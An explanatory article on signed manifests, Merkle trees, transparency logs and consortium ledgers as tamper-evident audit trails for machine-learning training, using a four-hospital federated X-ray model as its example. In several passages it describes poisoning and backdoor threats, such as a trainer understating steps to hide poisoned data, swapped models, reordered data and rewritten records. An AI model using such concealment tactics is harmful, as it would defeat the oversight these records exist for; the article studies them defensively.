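# Signed records and consortium blockchains as audit trails for machine-learning training

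## What a training audit trail records and what it is meant to show

An audit trail for a machine-learning model is an ordered set of records of the data used to build it, the code that ran, and later changes to the model. Developers keep it so that someone who was not present, such as a regulator or a court, can check the history. The methods come from cryptography (hashes and digital signatures) and from ledgers that several organisations keep together, usually called blockchains.

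Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a health system that uses an AI assistant to draft visit notes. Some months after launch, its patient-safety office notices a cluster of cases in which abnormal test results were followed up late, and in many of them the clinician had used the assistant. To find out whether the assistant played a part, the office has to know which version was running, what data had shaped it and who approved the wider rollout. Those details are spread across vendor documents, experiment trackers and email threads, so a reliable timeline is hard to rebuild. The audit trail proposed in the paper would run from the first data collection to monitoring in daily use. Training is an early part of that trail, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*,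 want regulators and consumers to be able to verify that part in particular, including whether a developer used specific harmful data.

### From data to model

A model that reads X-rays is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer starts with initial parameters and a dataset, such as X-rays labeled with doctors' diagnoses. Software takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This adjustment is called a model update, and the software makes one for each batch, often many thousands in total. The developer occasionally saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. The last copy is the final model.

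Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, writes one training step as a function T that takes the current model and a batch and returns the next model. A whole run is then a chain: f₁ = T(f₀, batch 1), f₂ = T(f₁, batch 2), and so on to the final model fₖ. An audit trail looks feasible because the starting model, the training procedure (including settings and random seeds) and the ordered list of batches together determine fₖ, so a fairly compact record can account for the result. Berghoff points out that nobody can in general derive reliable statements about what happened during training from the finished parameters alone. Most of the history is therefore lost unless the developer recorded it at the time.

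In practice, a training record may not determine the final model exactly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, notes that hardware noise makes repeated runs of the same sequence of updates diverge. An auditor who reruns everything therefore repeats all the training computation and still may not get exactly the recorded model.

Hospitals often cannot pool their patients' images in one place. Federated learning lets them train a shared model while each keeps its own data and sends out only model updates. In each round, an aggregator sends the current shared model to every participant. Each participant trains it for a while on its own data and returns the resulting update. The aggregator then merges the updates, typically by some form of averaging, into the next shared model. *zkFL-Health* (2025) describes a design of this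 type for hospitals, laboratories and research institutes, and prefers a blockchain run by the participants as the log.

Suppose four hospitals, A, B, C and D, train a shared X-ray model in this way over 12 rounds. Each holds 1,048,576 images (2²⁰, to keep the arithmetic easy) and runs one ledger node, a computer with its own copy of the shared record. The run involves four datasets, one starting model, 48 hospital updates and 12 successive shared models. A regulator who did not observe the training later wants to know which images and updates produced the model now in use on the wards.

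### Tools borrowed from time-stamping

The tools that could support a training audit trail are older than modern machine learning. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to prove when somebody had written a file. Inventors had long relied on laboratory notebooks with sewn-in numbered pages, no blanks, and a notary's stamp at intervals, but a digital file can be edited without leaving a mark. A time-stamping service could store a dated copy of every document, but Haber and Stornetta list four problems with this: the service can read everything, has to store everything, may lose or garble a copy, and could lie about the date. They then fix these problems in turn.

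The customer can send a hash of a document and keep the document itself, so the recipient neither reads nor stores it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The common function SHA-256 returns 32 bytes for a single X-ray or a whole archive, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. Some files must share a hash, since there are infinitely many possible files and only 2²⁵⁶ hashes, but finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that this would take the entire Bitcoin network about 36 trillion years at its 2015 speed. Publishing a hash is therefore a commitment to one file, which stays private but can't later be swapped for another.

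The service vouches for the date with a digital signature. It joins the hash to the date and time and runs both through a calculation that needs a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever made it had the private key, but does not by itself prove who that was.

A timestamping service could still lie about dates, so Haber and Stornetta put into each certificate the details of the previous one and a hash that ties in the earlier links. To back-date a document, a dishonest service would have to work the document's hash into certificates that other customers already hold. It can't post-date one either, because the certificate needs material from requests that haven't come in yet. By their analysis, the service could then cheat only by fabricating a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.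 Publishing hashes from the chain makes that harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its current hash appears in the New York Times.

Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines, unpredictably, which other customers must sign the date. If half of all customers would cheat and 40 must sign, a forger needs about a trillion tries to get a set made up entirely of cheats. The four hospitals rely on the same idea, that a record is more credible when several independent parties witness it.

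Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, added the Merkle tree to the scheme to reduce the work of checking. Hospital A hashes each of its 1,048,576 images, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats. After 20 levels one 32-byte hash remains, the root, and changing any image would change it. If the regulator asks whether a particular X-ray was in A's dataset, A gives her the X-ray and the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root (640 bytes), and she recomputes the root. The advantage grows with the size of the record. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, found that proving one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of evidence with a plain chain of hashes and 3 kilobytes with their tree.

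Applied to training, the pieces fit together as in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026). Before training, the developer computes the Merkle root of the list of training documents. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer writes an entry with the step number, the batch, the model's test scores and a commitment to the new parameters. A running hash ties the entries together:

hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

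where ‖ means "joined end to end". Anyone who edits entry 5 changes h₅ and every value after it. The editor could of course recompute the lot, and the new chain would look perfect. The trick fails only against someone who kept one of the old values, and that is the case for giving copies to several organisations. A ledger, in this field, is an append-only list of entries. A blockchain is a ledger that stores them in hash-linked blocks, with copies on many computers, and a consortium ledger is a blockchain that a fixed group of identified organisations runs.

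Bitcoin popularised the linked chain in 2009, and researchers applied it to machine learning about a decade later. Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli (2020), in *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets*, extended an earlier ledger for federated learning to record the lineage of datasets, operations and models on the Ethereum blockchain. The same year, Berghoff proposed a signed hash tree covering a whole training run. Microsoft researchers followed in 2021 with VAMP, a system of signed records for data, software and models. In ProML, by Tran, Sabir and colleagues (2022), each organisation in a project runs its own node. General-purpose designs may not carry over well to machine learning. *SciCheck* (2026) objects that ledgers for scientific workflows require every task to be fully specified before it runs, a condition that deep-learning training does not meet.

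### Why "tamper-evident" is the accurate term

Product descriptions often call blockchains "tamper-proof" and "immutable", and some researchers do the same. Lüthi and his co-authors wrote that records on a blockchain are immutable and "therefore false modifications are impossible". Yaga and colleagues reject this description and call blockchains "tamper evident and tamper resistant" instead. They add that in a blockchain with a fixed membership, the owner or consortium can replace any number of blocks by legitimate means. If hospitals A, B, C and D all agree to rewrite round 7, their four copies will match, and the regulator won't detect the change unless she has an older hash or a newspaper printed one.

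Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a malicious record-keeper from destroying or altering files in its own custody. The achievable goal is to detect tampering, which requires someone to examine the log, no matter how good the mathematics is. "Tamper-evident" therefore means that a person who checks the record against a trustworthy earlier hash can detect any later change.

Haber and Stornetta observed that people seldom know in advance which document they will later want to alter. In round 3, Hospital B has no reason to think that its entry will embarrass it. By the time an accident gives it a reason to change the entry, others already hold the hash.

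### The argument in five premises

People usually hope an audit trail will show more than that a file is unaltered. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (the VAMP paper), write that once hashes authenticate the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list as a misconception the stronger claim that recording a model's data history on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. Inferring from a good record that a model is sound, meaning that it behaves as it should and has no planted faults, requires five premises.

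1. The record is unchanged since it was written. An insider with access to the storage threatens this by editing or deleting awkward entries after the fact.
2. The named party wrote it. The threat is a thief with a copy of hospital B's private key, who can sign entries as B.
3. Everyone sees the same records in the same order. A dishonest log operator can break this by showing the regulator one version and the hospitals another.
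4. The record is complete and true. A legitimate participant, signing with its own key, can enter a falsehood or leave something out.
5. A complete and true record shows whether the model is sound. Someone who plants harmful images before anybody hashes the dataset defeats this one without falsifying a single entry.

The conclusion needs all five, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which builds an audit ledger for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), makes the same point about its own three proofs and warns against merging them into one "audit score". A log with a perfect hash chain would do well on any such average even if it contained a false entry.

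Hashes, signatures and shared copies are meant to support the first three premises. VAMP's designers largely assume those premises, since their threat model treats the computers, the ledger and the key infrastructure as secure. These tools do not ensure that a record was true when it was entered, because a false record can carry a genuine signature, as it could in two examples. Tran and her co-authors describe a company that outsources model development to a contractor. Somebody bribes one of the contractor's staff to swap the trained model for a poisoned one, and the contractor finds out but keeps quiet to protect its reputation. In Berghoff's more technical example, a trainer understates the number of steps between two checkpoints and so hides a large dose of poisoned data.

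The last premise looks the weakest. Berghoff says his method establishes which data went into training but not whether anyone had manipulated them beforehand. Allen and colleagues add that even exact knowledge of the data doesn't settle how a model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment also matter, and that there is no generally effective way to find a hidden backdoor, even with the finished parameters. A model can also be bad without an attacker. Suppose hospital C X-rays its sickest patients on a portable machine, and the model learns to recognise the machine instead of the disease, even though every entry about C's data is accurate.

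Some uses of the trail don't depend on that premise. For example, the patient-safety office in the story by Ojewale and colleagues wants to know which version was running and what had gone into it, and the first four are enough for that.

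## Signed records of datasets, code and models

The first two premises are that nobody has changed the record since its author wrote it, and that the named party wrote it. Developers support both with a manifest, a signed record that names an artifact (a dataset, a program or a saved model), gives its hash and points to the artifacts that went into it. Most of the work in designing a manifest is deciding exactly what to hash and whom to trust to confirm who owns the signing key.

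### Making a manifest

Suppose hospital D wants to commit to its 1,048,576 X-rays before training starts. A single hash over the whole archive would reveal any change, but it would not help anyone find the changed image, and checking one X-ray would mean reading all of them. D therefore hashes each image separately. The pixels alone are not enough, because somebody could leave every image as it was and switch a label from "pneumonia" to "healthy". In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on attacks against sound classifiers, the bottom-level hash (or leaf) for each recording covers its label as well:

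leafᵢ = SHA-256(identifierᵢ ‖ labelᵢ ‖ hash of recordingᵢ ‖ hash of featuresᵢ)

The features are numbers that software extracts from the recording for the model to learn from. Switching one label changes its leaf, and therefore the root of the Merkle tree over all the leaves.

Whether D needs a tree depends on its size. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) acknowledges that a signed flat list of hashes would locate a single changed part equally well, and that one short root saved little on its test files, all under 2 megabytes. D's flat list would be about 34 megabytes, and checking a single X-ray would require fetching all of it. The same paper reports that when tables are compared by position, inserting or deleting one row makes every later row show up as changed. Removing a duplicate X-ray from the middle of D's list would cause the same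 problem.

D's software then adds descriptive fields and pointers to earlier manifests. The result might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Chest X-ray training set, version 3 |
| Size | 1,048,576 images |
| Hash function | SHA-256 |
| Merkle root | 32 bytes |
| Each leaf covers | Image identifier, label, hash of the image file |
| Made from | Hash of the manifest for the archive export; hash of the manifest for the labelling script |
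| Signer | Hospital D |

The "made from" entries are hashes of other manifests, so swapping in a different labelling script breaks the link. These links form a graph. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that research on lineage has moved from ordinary editable logs towards graphs of this type, in which one root fixes the data, scripts, settings and weights behind a model.

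Before signing, the software rewrites the manifest in a canonical form, with one fixed order of fields and one fixed way of writing spaces and numbers. Otherwise, two programs could save the same record with the fields in a different order. The two files would then have different hashes, and the signature check would fail. D signs the canonical bytes with its private key. Since the manifest contains the root, one signature covers all the images and labels.

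*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. For D, that means signing when the images leave the hospital archive rather than weeks later, when the training run begins.

Finally, before using the files, the training software checks D's signature with the public key, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. In the *Poisoned Acoustics* design, it does this before loading any data and stops if the roots differ. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that users check a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models locally, points out that these comparisons are only as reliable as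 the source of the expected hash. Someone who can replace a dataset on a website can probably also replace the hash printed beside the download link, which is the main reason to sign the hash.

### Checking hospital D's images by sample

Two years later, the regulator wants to know whether D still holds the images it committed to. She has only the 32-byte root from D's signed manifest. She picks an image number at random, and D sends the image, its label and the 20 hashes (640 bytes) that link them to the root. If the root she computes from these matches the signed one, the image and label are the ones D committed to.

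Suppose she does this for 300 images. If an X-ray takes 10 megabytes, D sends 3 gigabytes of images and 192 kilobytes of hashes, compared with roughly 10 terabytes for the whole archive. If someone has altered 1% of the images (about 10,500), each random pick has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that all 300 picks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered image. This hardly depends on the archive's size, and 300 picks would work equally well for 100 million X-rays.

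The figure depends heavily on the share of altered images. At 0.1% she would need about 3,000 picks for the same confidence. If an attacker had changed only 50 images, 300 picks would find one about 1.4% of the time, and she would be better off rehashing everything. She also has to choose the images herself after D has fixed the root, because if D knew the 300 numbers beforehand, it could keep those images intact and alter others. The sample can reveal only changes made after D signed.

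### VAMP and its chain of manifests

VAMP, a 2021 system from Microsoft, is Stokes and colleagues' adaptation to machine-learning files of AMP, an earlier tool that lets readers check where a news photo or video came from. The dataset's creator makes a manifest for the training and validation data, and other manifests cover the source code, packages and software containers. The model's creator verifies them all, trains the model, and signs a manifest for it. A user then checks that manifest before asking the model for predictions, and can check the input data in the same way.

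VAMP computes a single hash of a small file. It cuts a large file into consecutive chunks of fixed length and hashes each one, so that several processors can share the checking. Training software reads data in smaller pieces called minibatches (the batches described earlier), and a developer may want to check each one as it arrives, perhaps on every pass through the data. Minibatches from a text file usually differ in length even if each has 64 rows, so VAMP stores the starting position and length of every minibatch alongside its hash.

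Developers also try several minibatch sizes before settling on one, and the hashes for batches of 64 can't be used for batches of 128. The publisher therefore has to compute a set of hashes for every size that someone might want. For hospital D's images, sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256 would take only 61,440 hashes in total, or about 2 megabytes. VAMP calls these parallel versions of the same data "facsimiles", and it treats the split of one dataset into training, validation and test parts the same way.

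Stokes and colleagues record an artifact's lineage in what they call transformation manifests, which contain backpointers to the manifests of earlier artifacts. If hospital D fine-tuned (trained further) the finished X-ray model on its own images of children, the new model's manifest would point back to the shared model and to the children's dataset. Backpointers also link a model to its training and validation data, an uncompressed dataset to the compressed original, and a large model to the smaller ones that prepare its inputs. An auditor can follow them from the model on the ward back to its sources.

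A backpointer is only a statement by whoever signed it. VAMP can confirm that the children's dataset is intact, but the manifest doesn't prove that D trained on that dataset, or that it used no other data. A dishonest signer can easily leave out a pointer.

VAMP ties keys to names through X.509 certificates, the type that secure websites use. A certificate authority, a company or agency that checks identities, signs a statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. Stokes and colleagues expected this to work better for machine learning than for news, because there are far fewer datasets and models than photos and videos. That argument has probably weakened as the number of models on public hubs has grown.

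Stokes and colleagues assume that VAMP's own computers and key infrastructure are secure. They argue that people built those parts with security in mind, whereas training data circulates in many copies, rarely with more than an outdated type of hash on a website. Their point about training data fairly describes the problem VAMP addresses, which is a bad copy somewhere between the publisher and the trainer. They conclude that signed dataset manifests mitigate one class of data poisoning, a narrower claim than the prevention of poisoning attacks in the title. VAMP runs as a web service and also writes manifests to a ledger, which fixes their order, since a signer can set its own clock to any date. For the speed of these steps, they cite measurements from the media system.

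### Manifests in current practice

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) adopted the same idea in its standard for signed labels, called manifests, on photos and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the VAMP paper and extends manifests to datasets and models. C2PA calls the backpointers "ingredients". A fine-tuned model's ingredients are its base model and its fine-tuning dataset. Most dataset formats have no room for a manifest inside the file, so the manifest is stored in a separate file alongside the dataset.

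C2PA's advice on checkpoints is the most useful for an audit trail. It suggests treating each checkpoint as a separate artifact whose ingredients are the previous checkpoint and the training data. When a developer releases several versions that branch from the same run, anyone can then trace them to the checkpoint they share. Checkpoint manifests are optional, and a developer who does not plan to release versions from the checkpoints can provide a manifest for the final model alone. C2PA also warns that an attacker can poison a model through the order of its training data, so it favours credentials for each partition of the training set.

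Model publishers have mostly adopted a different, simpler standard. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A large model usually consists of many files, and OMS lists each file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine weights from one release with settings from another and every check would still pass. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers do not have to change their model formats.

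OMS accepts ordinary keys and certificates, but its developers prefer Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. A publisher with a long-lived private key has to guard it for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the training software proves its identity to Sigstore with a login token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, which is a public list, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, and a company can notice when someone signs a model in its name.

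Some model hubs have adopted signing, but checking the signatures lags behind. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has also integrated the format. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcement at download is still manual, so a model server may load a signed model whose signature nobody has checked.

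These signatures also cover only the last step of a training audit trail. Google (2025) described datasets as a planned extension, and Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources among the details they hoped to add later. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that Sigstore signs model files at rest and leaves out where the training data came from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that current approaches cannot efficiently bind signed statements about training data to the resulting models.

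Two older tools, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), come from ordinary software security. in-toto is a framework for signed statements, or attestations, about the steps in producing a piece of software. According to its *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject (the artifact's name and hash), a type, and a "predicate" that holds the claim. SLSA defines a predicate that describes a program's build. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the predicate's contents: the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the hashes of everything the build depended on. Google (2023) proposed combining SLSA with Sigstore signatures for models.

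Training is similar enough to a software build that signed build records should, in theory, work for it too. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), an in-toto attestation for a training run covers the versions and hashes of the datasets, how the developer sampled from them, the scripts, the software environment, the batch size, the random seeds and the type of chip. It also includes the hash of the resulting model, so nobody can attach it to a different one. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which the training platform writes a list of materials for each job and signs it with a single platform key. The prototype handles fairly small tasks on tables and images. A valid signature cryptographically ties the job to the platform, but not to the engineer who submitted it.

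The Coalition for Secure AI sorts signed statements into claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and other properties, such as a score on a named test. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

### What checking costs

People are unlikely to verify a model at every use if it slows their work much. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took 34 seconds to save to disk and up to 26 more to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest hashing rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes to hash.

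Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor, where the model has to be loaded anyway. A standard hash processes a file one block at a time because each step needs the previous result, but a Merkle tree lets thousands of threads hash different blocks at once and then combine the results. The largest speedup was 269-fold, for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3, which would cut the time from 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. The speedup with the more common SHA-256 was smaller, from 1.1-fold to 30-fold, because ordinary processors already have special circuits for it. Signing the result took 9 milliseconds.

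Datasets are harder to check because training software shuffles them and may mix several sources in one batch. Sentry therefore uses a lattice hash, which turns each image into a short row of numbers and adds the rows, so the total is the same in any order. If the four hospitals pooled their images on one machine, the software would keep four running totals and compare each with that hospital's signed figure. In a test on 50,000 tiny photographs, at the smallest batch size, checking took 13% of the data-loading time, down from 41% on an ordinary processor. On a text dataset the share fell from 76% to 5%. Stored hashes added 5 to 6.5% to the size of these datasets, and the overhead for D's much larger X-rays would be tiny.

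The totals, however, are complete only after a full pass through the data, so by the time the check fails, the model has already learned from the tampered image and the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Because the sum ignores order, it also can't detect the reordering attacks that C2PA warns about. As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, the hash of an image covers the raw pixels, so the check would apparently miss a switched label. Checking D's Merkle root before training would catch both a switched label and a tampered image, but the developer would have to read all the data once first.

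Gan and Ghodsi assume, much as VAMP's designers do, that the people who sign and verify are honest and that the key infrastructure is secure. Atlas, a related framework, runs its signing software inside trusted hardware to depend less on people's honesty. Gan and Ghodsi's largest test model is small by current standards. Still, overhead no longer looks like a good reason to skip the check, at least for models.

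### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature establishes that someone holding a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. To conclude that hospital D wrote them, the regulator also needs a certificate or login service that connects the key to D, and she has to trust that service. She must also specify whose signature she expects, because an attacker could alter a model, sign it under another name and get a valid signature. IBM therefore has users of its Granite models type the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com into the verification command. According to Google's 2023 proposal, a tampered model either fails the check or can be traced to the person who signed it. A thief with a copy of D's key would also pass the check, so a valid signature identifies D only as long as D's key stays secret.

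A signature does not make the signed content true, good or lawful. Hospital D can sign a manifest for X-rays with wrong diagnoses, or for images it had no right to use, and the signature will still verify. Kainan and Hershman (2026) write in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature on an attestation does not show that its claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating SLSA, in-toto or a list of materials as automatic proof that a system is safe.

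The Coalition for Secure AI agrees that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It relies instead on accountability, with users deciding which signers to trust, believing what those signers attest, and withdrawing trust if a claim turns out to be false. This is sensible, but it works only after someone discovers the falsehood. The coalition goes too far in its guide when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if a model fails. A signature on a faulty model looks more like evidence against its producer, who can no longer say that the faulty version came from someone else.

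The signature protects the manifest from tampering by anyone except the signer. Hospital D could alter its own X-rays, sign a new manifest with the old date and delete the original. Kainan and Hershman note that the signed envelopes in-toto uses do not prevent deletion. All 300 of the regulator's sampled images would then match the new manifest, and only an old root kept outside the hospital would reveal the change.

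## Who keeps the log, and when a consortium is needed

An old root exposes a rewritten manifest only if someone other than the signer kept the root. The keeper could be one company, a public service or the four hospitals together. The choice matters most for the third premise, that everyone sees the same records in the same order. Signatures don't ensure this, because an operator can show different readers different lists (equivocation) with genuine signatures on all of them.

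The hospitals' run produces 65 records: four dataset manifests, the starting model, and four updates plus one shared model in each of 12 rounds. Suppose hospital C's update in round 7 (record 38) contains a bug, and the aggregator merges it into the shared model (record 40). Someone could later hide this by deleting record 38, moving it after record 40 so that it seems to have arrived too late to be merged, or showing only the regulator an edited list.

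### Databases, hash chains and transparency logs

In an ordinary database with an audit log, the software adds a line to a separate table whenever somebody changes a record. This catches careless staff and outsiders with limited access. But an administrator who can edit the records can usually edit the log as well, so all three tricks work unless a reader kept a copy. Many training records have no better protection. According to *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), the experiment trackers that developers commonly use typically provide only unauthenticated metadata.

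A hash chain exposes edits, deletions and reordering to anyone who kept an old hash. If the regulator wrote down h₄₀ after round 7, and record 38 was later deleted or moved, she would get a different value when she recomputed the chain. She has to reread every record to do this, which is easy for 65 records and tedious for millions. The chain alone does not prevent or reveal equivocation, because the operator can keep two valid chains and show them to different readers, who would discover the difference only by comparing their latest hashes.

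A transparency log is a public append-only log, usually with one operator, that stores its entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree. The operator signs a new root as the log grows. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree, just as 20 hashes linked one X-ray to hospital D's root. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains every entry from an older version, in the same positions.

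Crosby and Wallach give a small example, a log that held three entries at the first visit and holds seven now. The regulator has both signed roots and none of the entries. The operator sends her five hashes:

- one that covers entries 1 and 2 together
- one for entry 3
- one for entry 4
- one that covers entries 5 and 6 together
- one for entry 7

She rebuilds the old root from the hashes for entries 1 to 3, leaving the rest of the tree empty, and the new root from all five hashes. If both match the signed values, the first three entries are unchanged, because the same hashes went into both calculations. An operator who had deleted or swapped one of those entries could not find five hashes that fit both roots. Doubling the size of the log adds only about one hash to the proof.

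Equivocation is still possible, since the operator can grow two trees and sign roots for both, and every proof will succeed within its own tree. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each signed root to auditors immediately, and auditors to compare the roots they receive, for example through a gossip protocol, in which computers repeatedly exchange their latest values. At least one auditor has to check each root, and at least one auditor has to be honest. If the operator knows that nobody will check a root, it can tamper with whatever that root covers. An operator caught equivocating has difficulty denying it, because it has signed two roots that no proof can reconcile.

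Web security adopted this design first. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, uses Crosby and Wallach's kind of Merkle tree. Hospital D can watch those logs and notice if a certificate authority issues a certificate for D's website to a stranger. Red Hat describes Rekor, the log where Sigstore records signatures on software and models, as the same idea for software signing. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the log returns an inclusion proof when a publisher uploads an entry, and that the publisher should store the proof next to the signed file. A user can then check the proof without contacting the log.

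Newer logs use witnesses to avoid relying on readers to gossip. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof checks out. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of the Go programming language's checksum database, whose users need not trust the log because independent parties check it continuously. Rekor took longer to add witnesses. Sigstore's first log dates from January 2021, but according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the developers did not enable witnessing until version 2.0.1 of the new software, in November 2025.

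Proposals for training records sometimes skip the problem. Atlas stores signed records about a model in a "transparency service". Spoczynski and colleagues list this service among the trusted parties, and they expect model vendors to be among those who run one. Their design can catch a cloud provider or a model hub that tampers with files, but if a vendor runs the log for its own training records, the third premise is only an assumption.

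### One record's path through Hyperledger Fabric

A consortium ledger has no single operator. In *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science*, Marchioro, Velegrakis and colleagues (2025) argue for one in research that spans many institutions, because a central keeper could lose records, track them incompletely or tamper with them, and scientists may need to check them decades later. They chose Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for consortium ledgers. Each hospital in their design would run a peer, which holds a copy of the ledger and runs shared programs called chaincode, and an orderer, which helps decide the sequence of records.

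Suppose the hospitals agree on chaincode that accepts an update only if it names the current shared model and the same hospital has not yet submitted one in that round. Following Hyperledger Fabric's *Transaction Flow*, hospital B's update for round 7 would take this path:

1. Proposal. B's software writes a request to run the chaincode with the round number, the hash of the update and the hash of the shared model it started from. It signs the request with B's key and sends it to B's peer, which forwards it to the other hospitals' peers.
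2. Endorsement. Each peer checks that the request is well formed, that nobody has submitted it before, that the signature is valid and that B may write to this ledger. It then runs the chaincode and lists the stored values it read and the values it would write. It signs that result and returns it, without changing the ledger yet.
3. Ordering. B's peer checks that the results agree, bundles them with the signatures and sends the bundle to the orderers. They put it in sequence with other transactions and pack them into a block, which contains the hash of the previous block. They don't judge the content.
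4. Validation. Every peer receives the block and checks each transaction for itself. It needs enough endorsements, and nobody may have changed the values it read since the endorsers ran the chaincode.
5. Commit. Each peer appends the block to its copy, marks each transaction valid or invalid, applies the valid ones to its database and notifies B's software.

The check for changed values matters when two hospitals write at the same time. Suppose the chaincode also counts the updates in each round, and hospitals A and B both submit when the counter is at 1. Both transactions propose to raise it to 2. If the orderers put A's first, B's is out of date by the time the peers reach it, so every peer marks it invalid and B's software has to try again. Hyperledger Fabric's *The Ordering Service* explains that invalid transactions stay in the block, so an auditor can see the failed attempts.

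Fabric counts approvals in two places. The endorsement policy determines which organisations must approve the content of a transaction, and the ordering protocol determines how many orderers must agree on the sequence. Hyperledger Fabric's *Endorsement policies* describes rules such as "A and B", "A or B" or "any three of these four". The default is a majority, which here means three of the four hospitals. Neither mechanism can make up for a weakness in the other. Even if all four hospitals endorsed C's faulty update, a dishonest orderer might still leave it out of the copy it sends to one peer if the ordering protocol is weak. If the policy required only one hospital's endorsement, C alone could enter a made-up update, and perfect ordering would deliver the same update to everybody.

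### Crashed nodes and malicious nodes

Fabric's usual ordering protocol, Raft, tolerates nodes that crash. The orderers elect a leader, which sends its blocks to the others, and a block is committed once a majority has it. Five orderers can therefore keep working after two crash. Raft assumes that a faulty node stops working rather than sending false messages, so followers accept the leader's blocks without rechecking the transactions. Barger, Manevich and colleagues (2021) add in *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus Library for Hyperledger Fabric* that by default a peer accepts a block signed by just one orderer. A dishonest orderer at hospital C could then send two peers different versions of block 8, each with a valid signature. It couldn't forge the other hospitals' endorsements, but it could omit or reorder transactions. Fabric's documentation states that its ledgers cannot fork, but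 under Raft this is true only while the orderers follow the protocol.

Protocols that tolerate malicious nodes are called Byzantine fault tolerant, or BFT. Barger and colleagues built a BFT protocol for Fabric that is now known as SmartBFT. A leader proposes a block, and the other orderers recheck every transaction in it. The orderers then exchange two more rounds of messages, and each signs the block in the last round. The signatures are attached to the block, so a peer or an auditor can count them without having taken part.

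Consider a ledger with n orderers, of which up to f may be malicious. A block needs signatures from a quorum of q orderers, and q must meet two conditions. The ledger has to keep working if the f malicious nodes stay silent, so q can be at most n − f. Any two quorums must also share an honest node. Because an honest node signs only one block for each position in the chain, this prevents two different blocks from being accepted at the same position. Two quorums have at least 2q − n nodes in common, and f of these might be malicious, so 2q − n must be at least f + 1. With q = n − f, this gives n ≥ 3f + 1, and at n = 3f + 1 the quorum is 2f + 1.

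| Organisations | Malicious nodes tolerated | Signatures per block | Smallest overlap of two quorums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

With SmartBFT, the four hospitals can tolerate one malicious node, and they would need seven hospitals to tolerate two. Raft also needs three of the four nodes, but SmartBFT has each of those three check and sign the block, whereas under Raft they copy it from the leader.

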